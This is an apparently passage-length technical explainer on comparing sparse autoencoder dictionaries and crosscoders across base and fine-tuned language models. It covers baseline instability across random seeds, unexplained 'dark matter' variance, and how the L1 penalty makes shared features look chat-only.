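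Testing every combination of latents would take too much computation, so the researchers used cosine similarity as a shortcut. For each latent in the larger dictionary, they found the most similar decoder direction in the smaller one. In GPT-2, latents with a similarity below 0.7, which they called "novel latents", tended to reduce the error, while those above 0.7, which they called "reconstruction latents", tended to increase it. For Gemma, they set the cut-off at 0.4.

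They then turned the smaller dictionary into the larger one. They first added the novel latents one at a time, then swapped in groups of reconstruction latents for the similar old ones. They repeated this from 768 latents up to 12,288, doubling the width each time. Some reconstruction latents resembled several old latents at once, as we would expect if they were compositions.

In a comparison of the two smallest dictionaries, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the larger one were novel. Adding these to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%, or about half of the difference in error between the two. One novel latent fires on the phrase "make sure", and the most similar latents in the smaller dictionary had cosine similarities of only about 0.3 with it. On text where this latent fires, the smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than on other text, while the larger dictionary's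 error was 0.29 higher.

Both dictionaries describe the same model. If the smaller one had come from a base model and the larger one from its fine-tuned version, a researcher could have mistaken all 657 latents, or 43% of the larger dictionary, for features that fine-tuning created.

### When matching by angle fails

A latent can fall below the cut-off without adding a direction. For example, the earlier mix of three perpendicular directions had a cosine similarity of 0.58 with each. An equal mix of n perpendicular directions has a similarity of 1/√n with each, or about 0.71 for two. A cut-off of 0.7 therefore classes a two-way mix as old and a three-way mix as new, even if the base dictionary has a latent for each direction in both mixes. With a cut-off of 0.4, equal mixes of up to six directions count as old.

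The reconstruction check can correct this mistake. Suppose a base-model activation contains all three directions at strength 1, and the base dictionary reconstructs it perfectly. Adding the latent for the three-way mix doubles the reconstruction and raises the squared error from 0 to 3, which shows that the latent is redundant.

However, the check means something different when the two dictionaries come from different models. If adding a latent from the fine-tuned model's dictionary reduces the error on the base model's activations, the base dictionary was missing something the base model already represented. Leask and colleagues would call such a latent novel, but here the lower error is evidence that fine-tuning did not create the feature. If the latent never fires on the base model's activations, we cannot tell from the check whether the base model lacks the feature or the test text did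 not activate it.

Adding a latent can also fail to reveal a direction that really is new. Suppose a latent in the fine-tuned model's dictionary points along (0.8, 0.6), where the first coordinate is along an old direction and the second is along a new one. Its cosine similarity with the old latent is 0.8, so it counts as a match.

The reconstruction check fails in the same way. When the fine-tuned model's activation is (0.8, 0.6), the base dictionary reconstructs (0.8, 0), with a squared error of 0.36. Adding the new latent changes the reconstruction to (1.6, 0.6) and raises the error to 0.64, so the latent looks redundant. But replacing the old latent with the new one reduces the error to zero, which is a reason to try swapping latents as well as adding them.

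### Meta-SAEs

To recognise a composition, we need to compare a latent with combinations of other latents. We learn more if we limit these combinations to a few latents, because a dictionary usually has far more latents than the activation has dimensions, and some combination of them can usually produce almost any direction.

Leask and colleagues tested this with a meta-SAE, a sparse autoencoder trained on the decoder directions of another dictionary. They trained it on the 49,152 directions of one of their GPT-2 dictionaries. It had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction.

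For example, the latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words starting with E. The latent for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. To check whether these breakdowns made sense, the researchers gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent out of five. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

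The meta-latents also pointed in similar directions to the latents of an ordinary dictionary of about the same size. So a small dictionary may have no latent for Einstein but have latents for several of the parts. If the Einstein latent were an equal mix of four perpendicular parts, its cosine similarity with each would be only 0.5, so at a cut-off of 0.7 it would seem to have no counterpart.

The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, however, so a latent such as Einstein's may also contain a part specific to it. A partial decomposition is evidence that the base model had some of the latent's components, but it does not rule out that fine-tuning added something.

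### How many latents fail to match when the model is the same?

Even two dictionaries of the same width, trained on the same model, can learn many different latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries on the same text in the same order and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They paired the latents of two dictionaries one to one to get the highest average similarity, once using the decoder directions and once using the encoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

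By this standard, two dictionaries of 32,768 latents for the small language model Pythia 160M shared only 42% of their latents, and two of about 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight.

Two later studies measured how often latents reappear across runs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2 in their main experiment and counted a latent as stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three dictionaries on Pythia 70M for each setting and counted a latent as stable only if it had a match in both of the others. Both studies compared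 only decoder directions, with a cut-off of 0.7.

| Model | Latents | How the dictionary limits firing | Stable or shared latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | keeps the *k* strongest | 30% |
| Pythia 160M | 32,768 | keeps the *k* strongest | 42% |
| GPT-2 | 16,384 | keeps the 64 strongest | 52% |
| GPT-2 | 16,384 | penalty, with about 62 firing | 81% |
| Pythia 70M | 8,192 | keeps the 64 strongest | 64% |
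| Pythia 70M | 8,192 | keeps the 256 strongest | 3% |

The studies used different definitions, so these percentages are not directly comparable, but they show that no single baseline applies to every dictionary. Leask and colleagues found 94% agreement in GPT-2 using smaller dictionaries trained with a penalty, which tend to agree more. The penalty-based dictionary in the table was more stable, but at similar sparsity it explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for the one that kept the 64 strongest latents. In the last row, most latents had stopped firing, but even among those that still fired, only about 16% were stable.

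Paulo and Belrose found that wider dictionaries overlapped less from run to run, while longer training increased the overlap. But when Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on up to 10 billion tokens, about 8% of latents still reappeared in almost none of the other runs.

Unmatched latents between a base model and its fine-tuned version are therefore evidence of a change only if they exceed this baseline. In the main experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues, a latent had on average about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run, so about 4,100 latents in a dictionary of 16,384 would have no match in a second run. If a comparison between a base model and a fine-tuned model left 4,900 latents unmatched, only about 800 of them, or one in six, would exceed the baseline. Even those could be splits or compositions, and the count would not show which of the 4,900 they were.

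The baseline should come from dictionaries with the same design, width and training text as those in the comparison. Ideally, researchers would measure it for both models, since one model's dictionaries may be less stable than the other's. Public dictionaries are not always suitable. Paulo and Belrose learned from the Gemma Scope team that all of its dictionaries started from the same seed, so agreement between them may not carry over to dictionaries with different seeds.

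Some comparisons of base and fine-tuned models already include such a check. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* reports training a dictionary of 15 latents with five different seeds. On average, 93% of the latents matched between two runs. The dictionary's small size probably helped, so one with thousands of latents might be less stable.

### Which unmatched latents deserve attention?

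A latent with an understandable label may not reappear in another dictionary. In one of the Pythia dictionaries, Paulo and Belrose found a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted very well where it fired, but the latent matched to it in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on something unrelated.

Unstable latents, those that seldom reappear, tend to matter less. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and more often responded to word fragments. Removing unstable latents from the reconstruction also worsened the model's next-token predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. An unmatched latent with a large effect on the model's behaviour is therefore less likely to result from the choice of random seed,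 though it may still be a composition of old directions.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable latents span much the same region of activation space from run to run, though their individual directions differ. They reproduced this with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had their own directions and reappeared in nearly every run. The other 20 shared a two-dimensional plane and had only about a 25% chance of reappearing. Each dictionary recovered the plane but divided it differently.

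An unmatched latent may therefore lie in a region that the base dictionary already covers. Comparing groups of latents can detect this, but comparing them one at a time cannot. Even if the region existed before fine-tuning, though, fine-tuning may have changed which directions the model uses within it.

Training many dictionaries takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues looked for ways to predict stability from a single run. The best single predictor was how close a latent's decoder direction was to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable latent picked at random, the stable one has closer neighbours about 82% of the time. Combining six measurements identified the stable one 87% of the time. The researchers had expected isolated latents to be more stable. They did not test the method on fine-tuned models. A really new feature in such a model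 might also be isolated, so a lack of close neighbours is not a good reason to dismiss a latent.

Fine-tuning is partly random. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-1.7B several times on the same examples of using software functions, changing only the seed. They applied the same pair of base-model dictionaries to every version, so differences between dictionaries could not affect the result. For each version, they recorded the 10,000 strongest links between latents that fired together, with one latent in each of two layers. They measured the distance between two versions as the share of links found in either version that were not found in both.

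The fine-tuned versions were 0.057 to 0.061 away from the base model and 0.034 to 0.038 away from one another. Fine-tuning had a real effect, since the distance to the base model was clearly larger, but any particular difference might not reappear in another training run. With DPO, a method that trains a model on preferences between pairs of answers, the two ranges overlapped. At 29 training steps, the distance to the base model was 0.032 to 0.036, and the distance between repeated runs was 0.030 to 0.033.

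Chen and colleagues also point out that a few repeated runs provide only weak statistical evidence. Even if the base model differed from four fine-tuned versions no more systematically than they differ from one another, it could still be further from all four than any two of them are from each other up to one time in five. A researcher who trains a separate dictionary on each model has to allow for this variation between models as well as variation between dictionaries.

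## What is in the part of the activations that a dictionary leaves out?

Even very wide dictionaries often leave out between a fifth and a third of the variance in activations. This remainder can contain a feature of the base model that no latent represents. Part of the remainder shrinks as dictionaries get wider, and that part probably contains features that a wider dictionary would find. The rest has hardly shrunk over the widths that researchers have tested, and its contents are less clear.

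### Two meanings of "dark matter"

Researchers call what a dictionary misses "dark matter", but they use the term for two different things. The first is features that the model has but the dictionary hasn't found. Chris Olah described these in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal research notes. One of the company's dictionaries had about 13 million features, including features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods. But Claude could also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections. Olah estimated that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks. If each of them has its own feature, the model has at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary. Most would be so rare that current methods might never find them.

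As with the London boroughs, however, the model may combine broader features instead of having one for each coffee shop.

The second meaning comes from Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, who use the term for the variance that a dictionary fails to explain. The explained share is

1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the average activation and E is an average over tokens. A dictionary that always returned the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

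The two kinds of dark matter overlap only partly. There may be very many rare features that together add little to the unexplained variance. Small errors in reconstructing common features can add a lot, even if the dictionary has a latent for each one.

### Why high explained variance does not rule out a missed feature

Suppose a feature of the base model is present on one token in a million and accounts for 5% of the variance on those tokens. If the dictionary leaves it out, the unexplained share of the variance rises by 0.05 × 0.000001, or five parts in 100 million. A dictionary that would have explained 90% of the variance explains 89.999995% instead. One percentage point of unexplained variance could consist of 200,000 such features, and fewer than one token in five would contain any of them.

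A component with a small share of the variance can have a large effect. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, who computed an activation vector for each of many concepts. From each vector they separated a component that typically held 6 to 7% of the variance, chosen for its influence on the model's next words. When they replaced this component with a second concept's, that concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. When they replaced everything else instead, it appeared in 5%. The experiment did not examine the part of the activations that a dictionary leaves out, and nobody seems to have repeated it independently.

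A dictionary can also explain much of the variance while finding hardly any of the features. In a test by Korznikov and colleagues (also described by Shi and colleagues), artificial activations contained 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. Dictionaries of two common designs, each with 3,200 latents, explained about 67% of the variance, but only three features had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. When some features were much more common than others, the same designs explained 71% of the variance and matched 7 to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common. But the result depends heavily on the design. In the first setting, a dictionary that kept the *k* strongest latents on each token matched nearly every feature.

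In some language models, a dictionary can explain almost all of the variance in the activations and still miss much of what lies outside a single dominant direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studied models in which a few coordinates take enormous values at certain positions in the text. In the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, these values put about 99.9% of the variance along one direction. The researchers' dictionaries explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. Leaving out the first token of each text solves most of the problem in Llama-3.1-8B, reducing the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen the share only falls to 99.7%.

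These large values also complicate the finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that unstable latents tend to matter less to the model. In five of the ten models that Delisle and Tan tested, about 44 to 48 of the 50 most important latents had no match in a dictionary trained from a different seed, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random latents. Several latents together reconstruct the dominant direction, and each training run divides it among latents differently. The parts of these latents that point in other directions cancel out, so removing one latent leaves the rest uncancelled and damages the model's predictions.

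The researchers largely fixed this by removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards. Between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 latents in the affected models then had a match. Anyone who takes a latent's large effect as a sign that it is not an accident of training should therefore check for a dominant direction first.

### The error that extra width does not seem to remove

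If a lack of latents were the only problem, the error should approach zero as dictionaries grow. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, found signs that it does not. They trained dictionaries of up to 16 million latents on GPT-4, keeping only the *k* strongest latents on each token. The unexplained share L for a dictionary of n latents roughly followed

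L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The first term shrinks as the number of latents, n, grows, but the second does not depend on n. With 64 latents firing (k = 64), the formula gives an unexplained share of 31% for 1 million latents, 26% for 16 million and 22% for a billion. The second term accounts for 19 percentage points of each figure. Raising k from 32 to 128 lowers that term only from 20 points to 18.

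Gao and colleagues had not expected a constant, because a dictionary with enough latents could have one pointing at every possible activation and reconstruct each activation perfectly with a single latent, though such a dictionary would explain nothing. They suggest that some components of activations have much less structure than others. When they trained dictionaries on random noise in 768 dimensions, the error fell as n^−0.04, compared with about n^−0.26 for GPT-2 activations of similar size. Doubling the number of latents thus removes about 3% of the error on noise and 16% on GPT-2. If real activations contain something similar to noise, the error on that part would fall so slowly that it would look constant.

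Curvature could have a similar effect. A few latents span a flat region of activation space, and a curved surface bends away from it. Zaher and colleagues fitted a constant term at the six Gemma 2 layers that had enough dictionaries of different widths. In both models, the constant was higher at layers where the activations were more curved and higher-dimensional.

Because six layers are not much evidence, the researchers also trained dictionaries on 150 artificial surfaces, varying curvature and dimension independently. The dictionaries reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly. For most surfaces, curvature was the best predictor of how much error remained at the largest width, 4,096 latents. They leave open whether this error would persist in an infinitely wide dictionary.

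A long tail of rare features might also look like a constant. In the simplest version of the model by Michaud and colleagues, where every feature is discrete, the loss falls as N^−α. If α is 0.07, one of the estimates they consider, a dictionary 64 times as wide removes only about a quarter of the loss. The constant may therefore include some of Olah's rare features. As Shi and colleagues point out, it comes from extending a curve beyond the widths researchers measured, and nobody has proved that it is a lower limit.

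### Predicting the error from the activation

The constant term led Engels and colleagues to study the error itself. They used 329 public dictionaries from two similar collections, Gemma Scope (for Gemma 2 2B and 9B) and Llama Scope (for Llama 3.1 8B). They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens from the Pile and left out the first 200 tokens of each, because early tokens are easier to reconstruct. That left about 247,000 activations. They fitted their predictions on 150,000 of these and tested the predictions on the rest.

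They first tried to predict the size of the error from the activation x. For each dictionary, they fitted a vector a so that the dot product a · x came as close as possible to the squared length of the error on each token. These predictions had an R² of 70 to 95%, where 100% is a perfect prediction and 0% is no better than always guessing the average. The predictions were less accurate in the first and last few layers. Outside the first few layers, using the activation gave much better predictions than using the token itself, the activation's length or how well the model predicted the text.

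Missing features could explain this result. Suppose that a dictionary lacks latents for two features with perpendicular directions y₁ and y₂, and that the first always has strength 2 when present and the second strength 3. The squared error is 0 if neither is present, 4 if only the first is, 9 if only the second is, and 13 if both are. The activation's dot product with a = 2y₁ + 3y₂ predicts all four values exactly, as long as the model's other features are perpendicular to these two.

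The researchers then tried to predict the error vector itself by multiplying the activation by a matrix. R² ranged from 15% to 72% and was lower for wider dictionaries and for those with more latents firing. Gemma Scope's reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations, but this does not fully explain what the matrix predicted, because the predicted error had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activation. Shi and colleagues caution that these scores are averages over coordinates, so an R² of 50% does not necessarily mean that the matrix predicts half of the total error.

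A matrix is useful here because it can pick out a feature the dictionary has missed entirely. Suppose an activation is (p, q), where p and q are the strengths of two perpendicular features. If the dictionary has a latent only for the first, the error is (0, q), and a matrix can reproduce this by keeping only the second coordinate. Now suppose the dictionary also has a latent for the second feature, but that latent fires only when q is above some threshold. The error is then (0, q) below the threshold and close to zero above it, which no matrix can reproduce exactly.

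### Absent features, linear error and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues call the part that the matrix predicts linear error and the rest nonlinear error. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, nonlinear error stayed about constant as dictionaries widened, provided that about the same number of latents fired. The linear part shrank. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 latents firing, they fitted the total unexplained share as

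0.186 + 2.708 × width^−0.317

They attributed the part of the error that shrinks as the dictionary gets wider to absent features, meaning features that a larger dictionary would have latents for. Some linear error would remain even if this part disappeared. The table gives approximate shares of the total variance, calculated from the fitted curve and from their finding that linear and nonlinear error were about equal at 16,384 latents.

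| Part of the error | 16,384 latents | About 1 million latents | Unlimited width (extrapolated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent features | 12% | 3% | 0% |
| Remaining linear error | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Nonlinear error | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Total | 31% | 22% | 19% |

Middle layers may be the only ones where the nonlinear error stays constant as dictionaries grow. At four other layers, it fell somewhat with larger dictionaries, though there were too few dictionaries to be sure.

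Larger dictionaries also had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. Multiplying a small dictionary's squared error on each token by a constant predicted a larger dictionary's error well, though less well when their widths were far apart. In a sample of 100 tokens, the linear error shrank as width increased, while the nonlinear error on each token stayed about the same. So if several base-model dictionaries of different widths all lack a latent for a concept, they may all be failing on the same tokens, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems that the base model lacks the concept.

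### Do the two kinds of error differ?

If linear error consists largely of missing features, a new dictionary should learn it more easily than nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues split the error of a dictionary with 16,384 latents into its linear and nonlinear parts and trained a new dictionary on each. The new dictionaries left 54% of the variance unexplained for linear error and 59% for nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues then had a language model describe 1,000 latents from each new dictionary and use the descriptions to predict where the latents fired. The predictions were about five percentage points more accurate for the dictionary trained on linear error.

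Both differences are in the expected direction, but they are small. The dictionary trained on the nonlinear error still explained 41% of it, so that error probably contains some structure a dictionary can learn.

Nonlinear error also affects what the model does. When the researchers replaced the model's activations with reconstructions, its next-word predictions got worse. Adding back either kind of error improved the predictions roughly in proportion to the size of the error added, though linear error may have helped slightly more. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their 16-million-latent dictionary, its predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. A crosscoder's error can also contain information about how the chat model behaves.

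Nonlinear error does not seem to come mainly from a poor choice of latents. Engels and colleagues kept a dictionary's decoder directions but used a slower search to choose which latents fire on each token. This reduced the total error by 3 to 5% and left the nonlinear error almost unchanged.

They also checked their interpretation on activations whose contents they knew. They used a dictionary's reconstructions as activations and passed them through the dictionary again. They added random noise to these activations to imitate dense structure, which is spread over too many directions for a few latents to capture, and added noise to the new reconstructions to imitate the dictionary's mistakes. Their estimate of dense structure had a correlation of 0.98 with the first noise, and their estimate of the dictionary's mistakes had a correlation of 0.90 with the second.

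But the method failed on activations built from random directions instead of a real dictionary's latents, even without added noise. The interpretation therefore depends on the model's real features being arranged much like the latents that dictionaries find.

### Which parts could hold a base-model feature?

A feature that a wider dictionary would find is most likely to be in the part of the error that shrinks with width. At 16,384 latents, that part is about two-fifths of the error in the table, so a missing latent in a dictionary of that size is weak evidence that the base model lacks the feature. However, extra latents can also reduce the error by tiling a manifold, without finding new features.

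The training text matters here too. The medical dictionaries in *Resurrecting the Salmon* explained about 15 to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope's.

A missed feature is less likely to be in the remaining linear error. If that error consists of dense structure, someone who knows what to look for might read a property from it with a linear probe, but adding latents to the dictionary would probably not produce a latent for that property. If part of the error comes from rare features and shrinks slowly as the dictionary widens, a much wider dictionary would find some of those features.

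Nonlinear error probably consists largely of mistakes in reconstructing features that already have latents, so widening the dictionary alone would probably not reduce it much. It could still include weak occurrences of a base-model feature. Suppose a token has 100 features, each with its own latent, but only 60 latents can fire. The 40 weakest features go into the error, however wide the dictionary is. If fine-tuning strengthens one of them into the top 60, its latent starts firing and the feature may look new. Letting more latents fire would capture more of these weak features, and Engels and colleagues found less nonlinear error in dictionaries where more latents fired.

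This breakdown is little help with the very rare features that Olah described. A feature present on one token in a million has about a 78% chance of never appearing in 247,000 tokens. The matrix would then have been fitted without any examples of the feature, so if the base model has it, we cannot tell from these measurements which part of the error contains it.

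## How can a dictionary trained on both models mark a shared feature as new?

A crosscoder is a single dictionary for both models, with one decoder direction per model for each latent. If the base model's direction has almost no length, the feature looks new. But the sparsity penalty in the original design can shrink that direction to zero even when the base model has the feature. When Minder and colleagues compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, about two-thirds of the latents that looked new had a substantial presence in the base model.

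### How a crosscoder labels its latents

Researchers run the same text through both models and collect a pair of activations for each token, x(base) and x(chat). The encoder reads both and computes one number fᵢ for each latent, so a latent fires for both models or for neither. The decoder then uses these numbers to rebuild each activation from that model's own directions. Leaving out fixed offsets, the reconstructions are

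x̂(base) = Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ(base) and x̂(chat) = Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ(chat)

Lindsey and colleagues trained the crosscoder to lower the errors on both models plus a penalty, known as an L1 penalty:

‖x(base) − x̂(base)‖² + ‖x(chat) − x̂(chat)‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(‖dᵢ(base)‖ + ‖dᵢ(chat)‖)

The directions can vary in length, unlike those in an ordinary sparse autoencoder, because the penalty includes their lengths. Halving fᵢ and doubling both directions leaves the penalty unchanged. If only the chat model uses a concept, a base direction would add to the penalty without improving the reconstruction, so training shortens it towards zero.

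The relative norm difference measures this:

Δ = ½ (1 + (‖d(chat)‖ − ‖d(base)‖) / max(‖d(chat)‖, ‖d(base)‖))

Δ is 1 if the base direction has length zero, 0 if the chat direction does, and 0.5 if they are equally long. Minder and colleagues label a latent "chat-only" if Δ is at least 0.9, "base-only" if it is at most 0.1, and "shared" if it is between 0.4 and 0.6. A chat-only latent can therefore have a base direction up to a fifth as long as its chat direction. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) uses a similar measure, the base direction's length divided by the sum of the two lengths.

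Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups. Between 4,000 and 5,000 were specific to each model, and nearly all the rest were shared. Some base-specific latents represented human-assistant conversations unlike those Claude is trained to have. But most model-specific latents had no obvious meaning, and the researchers called the work very preliminary.

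Minder and colleagues showed two ways the L1 penalty can produce the three groups from features that both models have. The groups therefore may not correspond to old, new and discarded concepts, as they had appeared to.

### Complete shrinkage

Consider a feature that points in the same direction in both models but is stronger in the chat model. When its latent fires at f, the feature has strength bf in a model's activation, where b can differ between the two models. A decoder direction of length c reconstructs it at strength cf. For each model, the latent then adds to the loss

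(bf − cf)² + λfc

The derivative with respect to c is −2f²(b − c) + λf, which is zero when c = b − λ/(2f). A length cannot be negative, so the best choice is

c = max(0, b − λ/(2f))

If f = 1 and λ = 0.5, the penalty reduces each length by 0.25, to a minimum of 0. A chat strength of 1 becomes 0.75, and a base strength of 0.2 becomes 0. Δ is then exactly 1, the same value as if the feature were absent from the base model. The lost 0.2 becomes part of the base model's reconstruction error.

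Those strengths would have given a Δ of 0.9 even without the penalty, just enough for the latent to count as chat-only. But the penalty can change the label. If the base strength is 0.4, the true Δ is 0.8, which is outside the chat-only range. The penalty shortens the base direction to 0.15, a fifth of the chat direction's 0.75, and Δ rises to 0.9. The distortion is greater for weaker features. With a chat strength of 0.5 and a base strength of 0.3, the penalty shortens the directions to 0.25 and 0.05, so the latent counts as chat-only even though the feature is 60% as strong in the base model as in the chat model.

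Wright and Sharkey (2024) had already derived this kind of shrinkage for ordinary dictionaries in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*. In five of the six layers of Pythia 70M that they tested, the reconstructions were on average less than 90% as long as the activations. Their derivation implied that shrinkage depends on a feature's strength and not its frequency, but in their measurements it was related to both.

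A feature below the cut-off has no working latent in an ordinary dictionary. A crosscoder can still keep a latent for it because that latent helps reconstruct the chat model's activations, and the missing base direction then makes it look as if fine-tuning created the feature.

The problem comes from adding the two lengths in the penalty. Lindsey and colleagues considered treating both directions as one long vector and penalising √(‖d(base)‖² + ‖d(chat)‖²) instead. With strengths of 1 and 0.4, this would shrink both directions by the same proportion, to about 0.77 and 0.31, so Δ would stay at 0.8. They suggested this version for work where finding model-specific features doesn't matter. The original penalty was therefore appealing partly because it pushes directions towards zero, but it does this to weak shared features as well as to features that one model lacks.

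### Latent decoupling

A shared feature can also look new when it is equally strong in both models. Suppose its strength is 2 in each. The crosscoder can represent it with one shared latent that fires at 2 and has a direction of length 1 for each model, for a penalty of 2λ(1 + 1) = 4λ. It can also use a base-only latent and a chat-only latent, both firing at 2, for a penalty of 2λ(1 + 0) + 2λ(0 + 1) = 4λ. The reconstructions are identical too, so the L1 loss doesn't favor the shared latent. If training produces the pair, a researcher will find a chat-only latent for a feature that fine-tuning didn't change.

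Training may even favor the pair when the concept occurs on partly different text in the two models. For example, both models might represent doubt when a text says "perhaps". The base model might also represent it in forum arguments, and the chat model when a user asks about next year's prices. The clearest description has three latents: a shared one for "perhaps", a base-only one for the forum arguments and a chat-only one for the prices. But two latents can achieve an equally low L1 loss. One covers every case where the base model represents doubt and the other covers every case where the chat model does, which frees a dictionary entry for something else. The chat-only label is then wrong for "perhaps", though correct for the questions about prices.

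In their Gemma crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs where a chat-only latent's chat direction and a base-only latent's base direction had a cosine similarity above 0.9. These pairs include only about 3% of the chat-only latents. But a search for matching pairs would miss cases of decoupling where several base latents together reconstruct what one latent represents in the chat model.

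Limiting the number of active latents breaks the tie in favor of the shared latent, because it takes up one place and the pair takes up two. Minder and colleagues trained a second crosscoder this way, using BatchTopK. For a batch of n tokens, it keeps the nk largest values of fᵢ(‖dᵢ(base)‖ + ‖dᵢ(chat)‖) and sets the other latents to zero. A token can use more than *k* latents if other tokens use fewer. The loss also omits the length penalty that causes complete shrinkage.

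They also tried giving each model its own limit. A shared latent then takes one place in each model's limit, and so does a pair of exclusive latents, so the limit should again favor neither option. This version produced more chat-only latents and more decoupling, but no more latents that were really specific to the chat model.

### Latent Scaling

A short base direction does not prove that the base model lacks the feature, so Minder and colleagues developed a direct check called Latent Scaling. It builds on the work of Wright and Sharkey, who rescaled the latents of a trained dictionary to undo shrinkage. For each chat-only latent, the method finds the multiple β of its chat direction that best fits the base model's activations:

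β(base) = the value of β that minimises Σₜ ‖βfₜd(chat) − xₜ(base)‖²

Here t runs over the tokens, and fₜ is how strongly the latent fires on token t. The solution is

β(base) = Σₜ fₜ(d(chat) · xₜ(base)) / (‖d(chat)‖² Σₜ fₜ²)

The researchers calculate β(chat) in the same way from the chat model's activations and take the ratio ν = β(base)/β(chat). A value near 0 suggests that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a value near 1 suggests that it is equally present in both models.

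Suppose the latent fires either at 1 or not at all, its direction has length 1, and the feature is either present at strength α or absent. Then β is α times the probability that the feature is present when the latent fires. So ν is 0.5 if, when the latent fires, the feature is always present in the base model at half its chat strength, or present at full strength but only half the time.

To find out why a latent was mislabelled, Minder and colleagues repeat the calculation on two parts of the activations. For the error ratio, they fit the latent to each model's reconstruction error, after leaving that latent out of the reconstruction. A high value is a sign of complete shrinkage, because the base model has something along the latent's direction that no latent reconstructs. For the reconstruction ratio, they fit the latent to the two reconstructions. A high value is a sign of decoupling, because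 other latents already reconstruct the feature in the base model.

The table applies both ratios to a feature of strength 1 in the chat model, again with f = 1 and λ = 0.5.

| The feature in the base model | Length of the latent's base direction | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strength 0.2, with no latent reconstructing it | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Strength 1, reconstructed by a separate base-only latent | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
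| Strength 1, reconstructed by the same latent | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |

The first three latents all have a Δ of 1, but only the first represents something new. (The 0.25 in the third row is the part of the feature that the penalty prevents the base-only latent from reconstructing.)

Minder and colleagues call a latent "chat-specific" if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. They set these thresholds above zero because a new feature's direction usually overlaps with the directions of other features, so it will fit the base model's activations to some extent. But an old feature also meets the thresholds if it is present in the base model at, say, 40% of its chat strength and other latents reconstruct it there.

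Latent Scaling also measures only along the chat direction. If the base model represents the same property just as strongly along a direction whose cosine similarity to the chat direction is 0.3, ν will be about 0.3 and the feature may look new, although fine-tuning has only rotated it. Such rotation may be fairly common. In Claude 3 Sonnet, almost all of the shared latents had closely aligned directions in the two models, but for a few thousand the alignment was very low or negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way.

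### How many chat-only latents pass the test?

Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using a mixture of web and chat text. Each crosscoder had 73,728 latents, about 100 of which fired on each token.

| Label | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |

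Δ alone would suggest that the L1 crosscoder found over 20 times as many new concepts. But 2,132 of its 3,176 chat-only latents (67%) had a ratio above 0.6, and only 13 had both ratios below 0.2. Many of the chat-only latents had reconstruction ratios as high as those of shared latents, which suggests decoupling. Error ratios reached about 0.5, so complete shrinkage also occurred.

In the BatchTopK crosscoder, only one of the 134 chat-only latents had a ratio above 0.6. To compare equal numbers of latents, the researchers also took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest Δ, and more of these passed at every threshold they tried. The BatchTopK crosscoder had 301 latents with both ratios below 0.2, more than twice the number labelled chat-only. With this design, a Δ of at least 0.9 is therefore good evidence that a latent is specific to the chat model, but a latent with a lower Δ may be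 specific to it too.

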